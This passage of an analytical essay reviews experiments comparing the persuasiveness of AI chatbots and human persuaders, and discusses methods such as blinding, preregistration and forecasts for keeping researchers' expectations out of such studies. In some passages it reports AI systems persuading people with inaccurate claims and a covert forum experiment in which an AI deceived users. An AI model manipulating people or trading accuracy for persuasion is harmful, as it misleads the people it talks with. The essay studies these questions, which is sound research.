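The most likely reason is that longer and faster messages contain more information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had linked a model's persuasiveness to its information density, the number of checkable claims it makes in a conversation. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the constraint cut the AI's average from about 37 claims to about 12. People's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the chat. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

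The claims could persuade people without being true. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. The earlier experiments also found that the prompts and training that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. A human persuader who checks a statistic before using it is therefore at a disadvantage in a test that measures only attitude change.

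Liu and colleagues suggested another explanation, that Claude won by sounding more certain. It used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and these predicted whether people chose its answer. But in the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the AI used fewer such words than people did, and taking them into account did not reduce its lead. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where a partner who seems sure may know the answer.

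The number of claims doesn't explain everything, however. The reported increase of 54%, or about 1.6 claims, implies that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, while the constrained AI made about 12. On the logarithmic scale that Hackenburg and colleagues used, that gap is almost as large as the AI's fall from 37 claims to 12. If that fall caused the AI's whole loss of 4.2 pp, the debaters should have been about 3.6 pp behind the constrained AI, but they were level with it. Either they did something else well, such as choosing claims that suited the person, or the constraint harmed the AI in other ways.

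The delay could have affected the AI's persuasiveness in several ways. A minute and a half of silence may bore the person waiting. A debater spends that time thinking and typing, but the AI gains nothing from it. The constraint also made the AI seem more human, by 7.5 points out of 100, which could have changed how people treated its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues limited length and speed together, so we can't tell from their result which limit mattered more.

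### An unfair advantage or the ability itself?

If the aim is to learn whether AI argues better than people, giving both sides equal space seems to remove an unfair advantage. This follows Firestone's advice to give machines human limits. Programs that beat people at video games, Firestone notes, often see the whole map at all times and react faster than any human can, so their wins may be little evidence of good strategy. Similarly, a persuader who can send five times as many words can include every argument instead of choosing the one that suits the listener. With equal space, the AI was no better than well-prepared debaters. On this view, its lead came from writing fast, and a headline about superhuman powers of argument would be wrong.

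The objection is that the constraint removes part of the ability being tested. Persuasive effect measures only how far attitudes change, and supplying a lot of relevant information quickly is one way to change them. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited debaters because they train to produce large amounts of evidence at speed. If a debater could type 300 good words in a second, people would still call that debater persuasive. Campaigns also have no reason to delay their chatbots' replies outside the laboratory.

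Millière and Rathkopf's ideas support this objection. They treat an obstacle as irrelevant to a test when it is independent of the ability being tested, as answering questions about grammar may be independent of sensitivity to grammar. Writing speed is not independent of persuasion in the same way. Dismissing the AI's success because it depends on volume would come close to mechanistic chauvinism, especially since they ask whether a method works widely and the AI led on all ten policy issues.

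The objection to the constraint is stronger if the question is about persuasion, and the case for the constraint is stronger if the question is about skill in argument. The two are easy to confuse because they usually go together in people, who can't write fast enough for speed to make them differ. The result therefore supports the claim that current AI persuades better than experts in text chats, but not the claim that it understands its listeners better or chooses better arguments.

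Even as a test of argument, the constraint is not quite fair, because it equalises what the two sides write but not how they produce it. The AI still had its knowledge of many subjects, and the debaters could still use their time. Another test would raise the humans' throughput instead. Hackenburg and colleagues lowered it by disabling pasting, so debaters who had spent hours on research could not bring in finished paragraphs. People also could not type while waiting for a reply. If the gap closed when debaters could paste their own prepared text, or when several debaters wrote to one person together, this would confirm that throughput was the cause.

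### Which question each design answers

| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| AI replies against average forum comments | Would an AI account change more minds than a typical user of this forum? |
| AI against paid crowd workers in a quiz | Can a model steer people towards right or wrong answers better than ordinary people who are trying? |
| Unconstrained AI against debaters or canvassers | Would a campaign that works by text chat persuade more people if it replaced its experts with AI? |
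| AI against coached debaters | Can experts catch up by studying how the AI does it? |
| Constrained AI against coached debaters | Is AI more persuasive when it writes as little and as slowly as a person? |
| AI against canvassers for donations | Does the AI's lead extend to a small gift of real money? |
| Attitudes months later | How much of the lead from one conversation lasts? |

An expectation does the most harm when it leads a reader to mistake the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another. A sceptic can cite the tie under the constraint as proof that AI has no advantage, although no real chatbot works under that constraint. An enthusiast can cite the 8.2 pp lead as proof that AI beats human persuaders, but that lead was over random laypeople and shrank by almost half against the people best prepared for the task.

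## How the same results lead readers to opposite conclusions

Readers who know exactly which question a study answers can still draw opposite conclusions from its numbers. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 comparisons of models with people and found an average difference of almost zero. One reader takes this to mean that AI persuades no better than people, while another discounts it as an average over outdated models. Hölbling and colleagues think their result counts against both overoptimistic and sceptical accounts of AI persuasion.

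### An average near zero

The 95% confidence interval around the pooled g of 0.02 runs from −0.048 to 0.093. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier example, the interval runs from a human lead of 1.2 points to an AI lead of 2.3 points. The first reader can therefore rule out a large average advantage for either side in studies like these.

But the interval describes only the average, and the studies differed by much more than chance would explain. A rough calculation from the published figures, assuming the 12 estimates are equally precise, puts the true difference in a new study of the same kind between −0.23 and 0.28. On the same scale, this ranges from a human lead of about 6 pp to an AI lead of about 7 pp. The 4.6 pp lead over elite debaters in the 2026 expert comparison would fall within this range, so it doesn't contradict the older average.

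The second reader is right about the models' age. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching on 22 May 2025, the newest model they covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. When they added the studies in order of date, the average moved from a slight advantage for humans to about zero. But the later studies also used conversations more often, which could explain the trend equally well.

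Hölbling and colleagues' other analyses don't show that newer models did better. Model family, conversation format and topic made no significant difference when tested one at a time. Together, they seemed to explain 82% of the variation between studies, but this combined analysis also made GPT-3 look more persuasive, relative to humans, than GPT-4. It estimates six numbers from 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting chance patterns.

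Huang and Wang's earlier meta-analysis of AI persuasion can't settle the matter, because it must mainly cover older kinds of AI. It was published in 2023, and Hölbling and colleagues accepted only papers published after December 2022, so the two meta-analyses can share few studies.

Both readers would learn something from an experiment that tested an old model and a new one against the same human persuaders. If only the new model beat the humans, the average would be out of date. If neither did, the second reader would have to give up the objection.

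### A conclusion that changed within a year

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found chatbots more persuasive than the advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le all worked on the first paper too, so the change did not come from a new team with different expectations.

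In March 2025, the first team assigned 5,267 people to watch a real advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, chat with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watch an unrelated video. Across three political issues, the advertisements and the chatbot differed by 0.1 percentage points in the share of people they won over. On a five-point scale of agreement, the advertisements did slightly better (p = 0.018). In August 2025, the later study tested four newer models on 12,988 people. Both experiments included the same 43-second advertisement in favor of letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

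| Effect on support for the immigration policy | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, share of people in favour | 20.3 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Advertisement, share of people in favour | 19.1 pp | 13.5 pp |
| Chatbot, five-point scale | 0.476 | 0.569 |
| Advertisement, five-point scale | 0.510 | 0.415 |

The chatbots did not improve on the first measure. They took the lead because the same advertisement did worse than before. On the five-point scale, the chatbots gained about as much as the advertisement lost, and either change could be due to chance. The 2026 paper nevertheless concludes that recent gains in the models' general capabilities have made them substantially more persuasive. That may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

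The models changed, but the chatbots also wrote more. The 2025 prompt limited each reply to 60 words, and the chatbot wrote a median of 287 words per conversation about immigration. In August, the median for all conversations was 614 words. Limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead over coached debaters in the 2026 expert comparison, so the extra text could account for some of the chatbots' gain.

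The other comparison with an advertisement is less direct. A technical fault replaced the August advertisement about the minimum wage with a blank page, so the researchers used their March result instead. They adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants, which reduced the advertisement's effect from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points.

In November 2025, the researchers tested still newer models on 6,157 people without showing anyone an advertisement. They reasoned that earlier models had already been more persuasive than the advertisements and that they had reliable estimates of how well advertisements work. But the immigration advertisement's effect had just fallen by almost 6 percentage points between two very similar experiments, so it was not a stable benchmark.

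Readers who credit better models and those who credit the altered set-up should both want an experiment that tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a current model with the same prompt, length limit and advertisement. If both models beat the advertisement, better models could not be the explanation. If only the current model did, the 2026 paper's conclusion would be much better supported.

### Four reviews of one manuscript

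Peer reviewers judge a study before its reputation can influence them, and their reports sometimes become public. *Nature* released the reports on a study of voters by Lin and colleagues, which it published in 2025. The review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, also contains replies from the team of Rand, the corresponding author.

In the main experiment, 2,306 Americans talked with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Their preferences moved by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

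Referee 1 doubted that such a small shift would matter in a national election, where many other messages compete for attention. The referee also noted that the participants knew they would be talking to an AI and had chosen to continue, whereas real voters might be more distracted or cynical. Referee 2 found the same result especially noteworthy because many assume that people's strong opinions about Trump are almost impossible to change.

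The two referees accepted the same number but compared it with different things. Two or three points is small compared with what might decide an election, but large compared with how much a short conversation usually changes opinions of a famous politician. Neither judgement is a sign of bias. Referee 2 even wrote that the question came "without clear prior expectations", since a model can draw on psychology to make a convincing case, but people may discount its arguments because AI is known to be unreliable.

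The reviewers also differed over how worrying the study was. Referee 2 suggested that readers might find it mildly reassuring, as the AI was polite and fairly accurate. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu of the University of Amsterdam, who signed Referee 4's report, argued that the paper's warnings about democracy did not fit a study of one-to-one conversations. They also asked why anyone should be surprised that the AI was polite and factual when it had been prompted to be.

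Rand and colleagues responded with new experiments on elections in Canada and Poland. The effects were much larger, about 10 points among people who had supported the other candidate, which made a false positive much less likely. Referee 3 asked why the effect was so much smaller in the United States and suspected that the research design had a large influence on its size. The researchers suggested that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. An experiment could test this by using the same design for several candidates in one country, some famous and some obscure. If the researchers are right, the effect should be smaller for the famous candidates.

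In the second round, Referee 1 wrote that, after a correction for multiple comparisons, the effects would be about as large as those of earlier human campaigns. The researchers had already explained that such corrections change p-values, not effect sizes. The mistake favours a sceptical reading, but it is not evidence of bias on its own, and Referee 1 had no remaining concerns after the next revision.

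By the end, none of the reviewers objected to publication, although nobody had shown that the chatbot would change votes. The researchers had told participants the experiment's purpose before election day to avoid influencing the election, so they couldn't use real votes as a measure. A nonpartisan chatbot that encouraged randomly chosen people to vote would avoid some of this difficulty, because public records could show who voted. A clear rise in turnout would answer much of Referee 1's doubt, and no rise would count against the researchers' belief that such models could influence elections.

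### Good news or bad news?

The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) and Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* seem to discuss the same two studies, the one by Lin and colleagues and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The Star warned that people who want to spread an ideology or cause unrest could use cheap, openly available models to do it. Stafford called the findings good news because the models persuaded people with evidence and arguments instead of psychological tricks.

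Both conclusions have some support in the results. The most persuasive models in *Levers* were less accurate, which supports the alarmed conclusion. But telling a model to persuade regardless of the truth did not make it more persuasive, and Stafford takes this as a sign that lying has no special power to persuade.

Stafford's optimism depends on a prior belief that people will stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. A reader of the newsletter replied that even a badly corrupted model might stay persuasive if it seemed to be on the right side. The two then agreed that they differed only over how much trust such a model would lose, which someone could measure.

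In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust an unreliable model only when they found out the correct answer after each conversation. Voters rarely get such quick and clear feedback on a political claim. A longer experiment could give people fact-checks only occasionally, as happens in ordinary life, and track how quickly a dishonest model lost influence. A rapid loss would support Stafford's view, and a slow one would support the reader's.

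It is also uncertain how much the facts themselves persuade people. In Canada and Poland, Rand and colleagues told some of the models not to use facts, and those models were less persuasive. But the instruction also ruled out rationality and critical thinking, and Referee 3 described it as "extremely lobotomizing". In the 2026 advertisement study's conversations, explicit sources and numbers were unrelated to how much people changed their views, while calls to action, such as asking people to sign a petition, were associated with larger changes. This is only a correlation, and a model may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already being persuaded.

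Telling models to rely on information did not make them more persuasive overall in that study either. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. A better test would give people versions of the same argument that differ only in whether they contain true facts, false facts or no facts. If false facts worked as well as true ones, Stafford would have less reason to be reassured. If neither persuaded people more than the version without facts, both Stafford's explanation and the fear of invented evidence would look doubtful.

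Some disagreements between readers are easier to resolve. Stafford writes that the models in these studies didn't clearly outperform a static message, while Simon reports that conversation was much more effective. *Levers* compared the two directly, and Simon is right about that study. Lin and colleagues compared their AI only with advertisements from other experiments, so Stafford's caution is fair there.

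### How much of a laboratory effect survives?

Much of the argument about real-world influence depends on what share of an experimental effect would remain in ordinary life, and readers rarely state the share they assume. In 2025, Chen and colleagues described to experts an experiment in which a video raised support for an immigration policy by 16 percentage points. They asked how much of this effect would remain one day after people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The 12 academics and campaign practitioners who answered gave a median of 14%, but their answers ranged from 1% to 60%. From the same result, one expert would therefore expect an effect in ordinary life of 0.16 percentage points, and another would expect 9.6.

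Using these answers to compare costs, the researchers reported that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for an advertisement. They assumed that either would have a lasting effect of 5 percentage points under experimental conditions. They then kept all of this effect for the chatbot but only 1% of it for the advertisement, which was the lowest answer from any expert. The table shows their calculation repeated with the same share for both.

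| Share of the experimental effect that remains | Advertisement, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot, cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–$120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's cost from the first row and the chatbot's from the last. If the same share of each effect survives outside the laboratory, the advertisement is about 50 to 70 times cheaper, whatever that share is. It is reasonable to assume that the chatbot loses less of its effect, because people typing replies are paying attention, while people waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But if 14% of the advertisement's effect survives, as the median expert thought, the chatbot costs more even if it keeps its full effect.

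The researchers chose 1% because real campaigns often have very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They also acknowledged that they might be overstating the chatbot's effect. Simon cites almost the same cost figures as evidence that persuasion has become very cheap, but a reader who applied the same discount to both methods would conclude the opposite.

A field trial could replace the guesses. Researchers could randomly assign voters to see an advertisement or receive an invitation to a chatbot, then ask everyone's opinions in a survey that seemed unrelated. Because the survey would include people who ignored the invitation, the trial would measure how many people each method reaches as well as how much it persuades them.

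### Who would talk to a campaign's chatbot?

Simon doubts that AI will have a large effect, mainly because attention is scarce. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that political views are hard to change, that messages must compete to reach people, and that the participants in experiments were paid to chat. By September 2026, Simon accepted that chatbots could outdo experienced fundraisers in an experiment, which Simon would have doubted five years earlier, but still expected their influence to be limited.

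Experiments that pay everyone to take part would give the same results whether one unpaid person in two would talk to a campaign's chatbot or one in a thousand. Under Bayes' rule, these results should change readers' beliefs about how persuasive a conversation is, but not about how many people would have one. A reader who keeps their earlier estimate of that number is therefore not ignoring the evidence.

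In 2025, Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on Facebook-style advertisements through Meta that invited people to talk to their chatbot. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything, or fewer than four per thousand accounts. When they offered a $1 gift card, 248 people took part, but in 59% of the conversations the person wrote nothing.

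These figures support Simon's doubts about campaigns that have to recruit strangers. They show much less about the assistants that people already use, which would not need to advertise for conversations. The 2025 paper cites an estimate of 121 million daily users of six popular chatbots, and its 2026 successor warns that people who control a trusted assistant could use it for mass persuasion.

Researchers could test whether this danger is realistic by giving volunteers assistants that lean slightly towards different policies and letting them use the assistants as they like for several months. The warning would be less convincing if the volunteers seldom discussed politics and their opinions didn't diverge. If their opinions did diverge, people's limited attention would be a much weaker reason not to worry.

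### What missing effects can show

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the results of the 2026 expert comparison "definitive", while Linch calls the set-ups of such experiments "quite contrived". They disagree less than these quotes suggest, because Linch accepts the results but is ranking a much broader ability, which includes building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies. An experiment with a ten-minute chat could not measure all of these.

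Contractors hired by OpenAI rated GPT-4o's arguments at around the 78th percentile of users of a debate forum. In the University of Zurich's secret experiment on the forum itself, the AI reached the 98th percentile. Linch takes this as a sign that tests can understate a model's ability, rather than assuming that laboratories always exaggerate it. Linch also considers the secret experiment more realistic because it deceived people, as malicious persuaders would. However, the first figure comes from ratings and the second from changes of mind, so the gap may only reflect this difference in measurement.

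Linch and Tadepalli both rely on the apparent lack of real-world effects. The strength of this argument depends on how noticeable such effects would be. Suppose two readers both think it 80% likely that current models persuade as well as professionals, and both see only a 5% chance of obvious effects by now if the models do not. The first reader thinks there is a 30% chance that professional-level AI would have produced obvious effects by now. Having seen none, this reader should lower the 80% estimate to about 75%. The second reader puts that chance at 90% and should lower the estimate to about 30%.

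Even a very persuasive model may well have few visible effects, because few people accept an invitation to chat, and most of the attitude change in the expert comparison had disappeared ten months later. But a business that could raise more money with a chatbot than with its staff would have a strong reason to use one.

Fundraising may therefore be the best setting for a test. A firm could randomly assign potential donors to a chatbot or a canvasser, contact them in the usual way, and count how much each group gave over the following year. If the chatbot raised more, Linch and Tadepalli would have the kind of real-world evidence they say is missing. If it raised less because people ignored it or soon cancelled their donations, readers who expect chatbots' lead in experiments to carry over to the real world would have to lower their estimates.

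## How to keep expectations out of studies and out of their reading

A fundraising trial would show how chatbots perform outside the laboratory, but whoever chose the canvassers would still expect a certain result, and readers would still judge the outcome by what they already believe about AI. Some methods can limit the influence of such beliefs on participants, researchers and readers, though most of the evidence for these methods comes from fields other than AI.

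### Hiding the source from participants

The simplest way to keep participants' views of AI out of a comparison is not to tell them whether they are dealing with a person or an AI. This can work well for written texts, because researchers can edit both versions to the same length and format. In conversation, the style of the replies reveals a lot about who or what wrote them. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 in Jones and colleagues' experiment recognised it as an AI. Even when Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI's replies to human length and speed, the people it tried to persuade rated it as only slightly more human-like.

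People may also react to an AI's style without realising that it is an AI. In the earlier quiz experiment with paid human persuaders, Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models are more persuasive than incentivized human persuaders*, suggests that quiz takers may have noticed patterns in Claude's messages and grown sceptical without recognising that a machine wrote them. If so, asking them about their partner's identity would not have revealed this reaction.

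Researchers who can't hide the style can at least give everyone the same starting expectation by truthfully telling all participants that a computer will choose a human or an AI partner at random, with equal chances. People would still update their guesses during the chat, but nobody would start out assuming that every partner in an online study is a bot. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) also randomly assigned each participant's topic and side in its debates, so people could not pick the positions they argued best.

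A study also needs to check who participants believed they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask, to protect later conversations, but they could have asked a random group after the final rating and not invited that group back. Asking 600 people in each of two conditions would estimate the share who thought they had met an AI to within about 4 percentage points, and those 1,200 people would be less than a fifth of the study's 6,923 persuadees. An open question, such as "How would you describe your partner?", should come first, because some people don't wonder who wrote the messages until a researcher asks.

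Researchers can swap labels, as Haverals and Martin did, to measure the effect of a belief instead of trying to remove it. In a conversation study, swapping labels gives the four combinations of true and stated partner described earlier. The method requires deception, which researchers have to explain afterwards, and not everyone believes a false label.

### Fixing the plan before the results

Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their four experiments but not the later follow-up. They reused the preregistered statistical models for the follow-up, which left them less room to choose an analysis that gave the answer they hoped for.

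Researchers usually calculate how many participants they need from the size of the effect they expect, so a team that expects a large AI lead may recruit too few people to detect a small one. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this by recruiting as many people as their budget, schedule and participant pool allowed.

A registered report goes further than preregistration. A journal's reviewers judge the plan before there are any data, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. The reviewers can't mark down the methods because they dislike the result, as Mahoney's reviewers did in 1977. But they still know the hypothesis, and a reviewer who is sure that humans will be more persuasive than the model may not notice that the study gives the human persuaders no incentive to try.

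### Analysing the data blind

Even a detailed plan leaves some decisions open, such as what to do with participants who typed nonsense. In a blind analysis, researchers make these decisions without knowing how they affect the result. Stanford News (2015) describes how a computer alters the data so that scientists don't learn the actual results until the analysis is mostly complete. In psychology, according to *Flexible Yet Fair*, blinding takes at least two people. A data manager disguises the data, and an analyst settles the plan before the data manager reveals the outcome.

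In a persuasion study, the data manager could rename the AI and human groups A and B at random. This may not be enough, because an analyst who expects the AI to win will assume that the group with the larger effect is the AI. The data manager could also add a secret number to every attitude change in one group. If the AI is 4.6 percentage points ahead and the secret number lowers its scores by 7.6, the analyst sees it 3 points behind. The analyst can still see that excluding certain people raises A relative to B, but not whether this helps the AI or the humans. The data manager must also remove message lengths and response times, since long, instant replies would identify the AI.

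Ballot and colleagues excluded people who doubted that their partner was human, which probably made the human label look more effective. Blinding would have been useful here, because the analyst would have had to decide on the exclusions without knowing that they had this effect.

MacCoun, a psychologist, and Perlmutter, a physicist, want more fields to adopt blind analysis, in which researchers analyze disguised data, but they name two obstacles (2015). The disguise must leave enough of the data's structure for a proper analysis, and researchers need a reason to adopt a method that makes it harder to get the results they want. MacCoun and Perlmutter also say that scientists still need to test how well blinding and preregistration work.

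Another article in the same issue of *Nature*, *Many hands make tight work* (Silberzahn and Uhlmann, 2015), shows how much the choice of analysis can affect the result. Silberzahn and Uhlmann gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link. The median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card, but individual estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the other direction to a very strong link.

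The results of persuasion experiments should depend less on who analyzes them, because random assignment makes the analysis simpler, and Silberzahn and Uhlmann expect analysts to agree more on simple designs. The two published analyses of the AI's lead over elite debaters differ by 1.4 percentage points, while replacing the debaters with random laypeople changes the lead by 3.6 points. Researchers choose the comparison group before they have any data, so blind analysis can't keep their expectations out of that choice.

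### Agreeing on the test with critics

Researchers can reduce the influence of their expectations on a study's design by planning it with people who expect a different result. *How Scientists Fool Themselves* lists collaboration with academic rivals among the ways to reduce bias. A critic helped Silberzahn and Uhlmann correct one of their own findings. They had reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as König (king), were more likely to become managers. Uri Simonsohn, a psychologist who doubted this, asked for the data and found no link with a different method. Silberzahn and Uhlmann agreed that his method was better, and all three published the correction together.

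It would have been better to have that discussion before publication. For a study of AI persuasion, a sceptic and an enthusiast could agree in advance on who the human persuaders are, how long they prepare, whether they may paste in text and when to take the final measurement. If they can't agree whether to limit how fast and how much the AI writes, they can include both versions, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

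The two sides should also write down what they would conclude from each possible result, because agreeing on a design does not guarantee that they will agree on what the results mean. The forecasters and experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk hardly converged after months of discussion. But a sceptic who has agreed in writing that the debaters had enough time to prepare will find it harder to complain about preparation time if the debaters lose.

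### Collecting forecasts before the results

In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) point out that scientists judge new results by how surprising they are, yet have no systematic record of what anyone expected. They propose that researchers collect predictions before a study. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes a website for this, where researchers post a 5- to 15-minute survey in which other people, mostly academics, predict the results.

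With a record of expert forecasts, researchers can compare a result with the average forecast as well as with zero. The observed AI lead of 4.6 pp over elite debaters would have suggested that experts overrated AI if they had predicted a lead of 8 pp, but that they underrated it if they had predicted a human lead of 2 pp. Forecasts also help with null results, which DellaVigna and colleagues say people often dismiss as unsurprising. That is harder to do if most experts had predicted a large effect.

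Forecasts show what people expected before a study, which is useful because memory is unreliable. They don't make anyone less biased when designing or reading the study. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI kept 14% of its effect at follow-up, while the human persuaders kept 5%. They write that the AI's effects might have been expected to fade faster, since its long, quick messages left people less time to think. Without forecasts from before the follow-up, we can't tell how many researchers would have predicted that.

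### How predictions about AI persuasion fared

No one seems to have published expert forecasts of the result of an experiment comparing AI with human persuaders. Existing predictions are broader and harder to score.

The best-known prediction about AI persuasion is by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Krywko (2025) reports in *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive* that Altman tweeted about two years earlier that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached general intelligence. The AI's 2026 victory over debaters and canvassers supports this for text conversations between strangers. But the prediction, as Krywko reports it, has no date and no definition of "superhuman", so if the AI had lost, Altman could have said that it was still too early.

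Other forecasts had a date but depended on a company's own assessment. OpenAI used to rate its models' persuasion risk from Low to Critical, and its o1-preview model scored Medium. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2025) asked whether a model would score High or above by the end of 2025. In February 2025, ten forecasters put the chance at 41%. A different group, on a second Metaculus page, put it at 15%. In April, OpenAI replaced its risk framework with one that no longer tracked persuasion. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a review of a survey that included the question, explains that parts of it could therefore not be settled. A forecast of an experiment's result would have avoided this problem, as long as someone ran the experiment.

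Researchers also predicted how model size would affect persuasion. In a March 2025 study described by Bocconi University in Italy, they compared single messages from 24 language models of very different sizes and concluded that bigger models alone would probably not increase persuasion dramatically. Three of the researchers, Hackenburg, Tappin and Margetts, later worked on the study in which AI beat the experts.

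These two conclusions are compatible. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two versions of one model, released seven months apart, that were the same size but differed in their later training. They differed in persuasiveness by more than the institute's statistical models would predict from 100 times as much computing power in the initial training. By 2026, someone who remembered that AI persuasion was levelling off, but forgot that this applied only to size, would have been badly wrong.

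In the same report, personalisation added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect, which contradicts a common fear that AI would persuade people mainly by tailoring messages to each person.

### Judging the methods before the result

Readers, like researchers, can look at results with the group names removed. A colleague could replace "AI" and "human" with "Group 1" and "Group 2", and the reader could decide how large and how certain the difference is before learning which group is which. Attitudes to AI made no difference to accuracy when Hemesath and Tepe labelled their tables with neutral names. But they did not test whether readers who first see neutral names keep their interpretation after learning the real ones.

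Readers can also read the methods first and write down how likely they think the study is to be sound before seeing the results. This is hard with most papers because the abstract gives the result, but a colleague or a language model could remove the result beforehand. The second study by Little and Nunnari gives some indirect support for this order, since people were less biased when they learned which side they were on only after reading the information.

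A reader who has written down a rating in advance may still change it after seeing the result. The more sceptical reader in the earlier example should lower theirs from 70% to 39%. But because the first rating is on record, a reader who drops from 70% to 5% can't justify the change by the surprising result alone and has to name a flaw they missed the first time.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a method that needs no preparation. In two experiments, one on biased assimilation and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, they either told participants to consider possibilities that contradicted their beliefs or gave them materials that made those possibilities easier to notice. Both approaches reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This makes sense, since most people already think they are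 being fair, and asking for fairness doesn't tell them what to do differently.

A reader of a persuasion study could ask, "Would I object to this if the humans had won by the same margin?" The question works best for particular features of the study. For example, a reader who would have accepted eight hours of preparation as enough if the humans had won should also accept it when they lose. The question works less well for judging the study as a whole, because a reader with good reasons to expect a human victory may fairly find a study more credible when the humans win.

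### Prompting scientific reasoning

Drummond and Fischhoff (2019), in *Does “putting on your thinking cap” reduce myside bias*, tested whether readers are less biased when they think more carefully. They ran three experiments with 2,299 Americans who supported or opposed the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law known as Obamacare. Each person read a news-style article about one of two real studies of the law's effect on young adults. The studies used similar methods but reached opposite conclusions, and the articles were otherwise identical. Participants then rated the evidence from 1 to 7.

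Some participants took a scientific reasoning test with 11 short problems at the start, and the others took it at the end. In the third experiment, another group took the test first and was also told to use the same skills to judge the quality of the article's science. The table shows how much higher people rated the study when it agreed with their view of the law.

| Experiment | Test afterwards | Test first | Test first, with instructions |
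|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.18 | 0.31 | – |
| Second | 0.66 | 0.65 | – |
| Third | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The test alone did not significantly reduce the bias in any experiment. With the instructions, the bias fell significantly, from 0.83 to 0.39 (p = 0.03). Drummond and Fischhoff conclude that people need a clear signal to apply their reasoning skills to the evidence in front of them.

The evidence for the instructions is weaker than this suggests. In the third experiment, the test alone reduced the gap by 0.34 points and the test with instructions by 0.44. The difference of 0.10 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.5, so the instructions may have added nothing. The gap without any help was also larger in this experiment than in the other two, which made a reduction easier to find. Someone should repeat the experiment with more people and a group that gets the instructions without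 the test.

The test did help people find a real flaw. In the second experiment, 81% of those who took it first chose the best criticism of the study from a list of three, compared with 73% of those who took it afterwards. A test of numerical skill had no such effect. People chose the best criticism equally often whether or not they liked the study's conclusion, although their ratings of the study were biased. A journal or newspaper might therefore get fairer judgements by asking readers for a study's main weakness than by asking them to rate it out of seven.

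### Committing to a conclusion in advance

Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, used people's own answers to judge how much they ought to change their minds. They surveyed 2,000 Americans about nine subjects, most of them political. On climate change, for example, people first guessed how many of the previous 20 years NASA ranked among the hottest on record. One group then learned that the answer was 19 and gave their views on climate change. Another group said what their views would be if the answer were 19, without learning that it was. A control group gave their views without being told the answer or asked to suppose it.

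People who considered the fact hypothetically said it would change their views, but those who learned it was true gave almost the same answers as the control group. This gap between predicted and actual change was larger when the fact was unwelcome to the person's political side, which is consistent with motivated reasoning.

Part of the gap may come from the design. People in the hypothetical group considered three values for each fact, one after another. This may have encouraged them to give three different answers and made them seem more open-minded than they were, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap was larger for unwelcome facts.

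At the end of the survey, the people in the hypothetical group learned the true facts and gave their actual views. They mostly kept to what they had said they would believe, but only on the question they had answered in advance. On a closely related question, they were almost as biased as people who had made no commitment. For instance, someone might keep to their commitment on whether climate change is happening but still not change their view on whether governments should act. A week later, some of the bias had returned even on the first question. People may have forgotten their commitment, or kept to it at first only to look consistent.

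A reader of AI research can use this method by writing down, before opening a paper, what they would believe if AI won and if humans won, and keeping the note. The note should answer each question that matters, because a sceptic who has agreed to accept only that AI persuades better than debaters in text chats could still avoid changing their mind about whether campaigns will use it.

### How sceptical would a reader have to be?

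A reader who rejects a result can also work out what they must have believed beforehand for the rejection to be reasonable. They do this by running the earlier calculation backwards, from the conclusion and the estimate to the prior.

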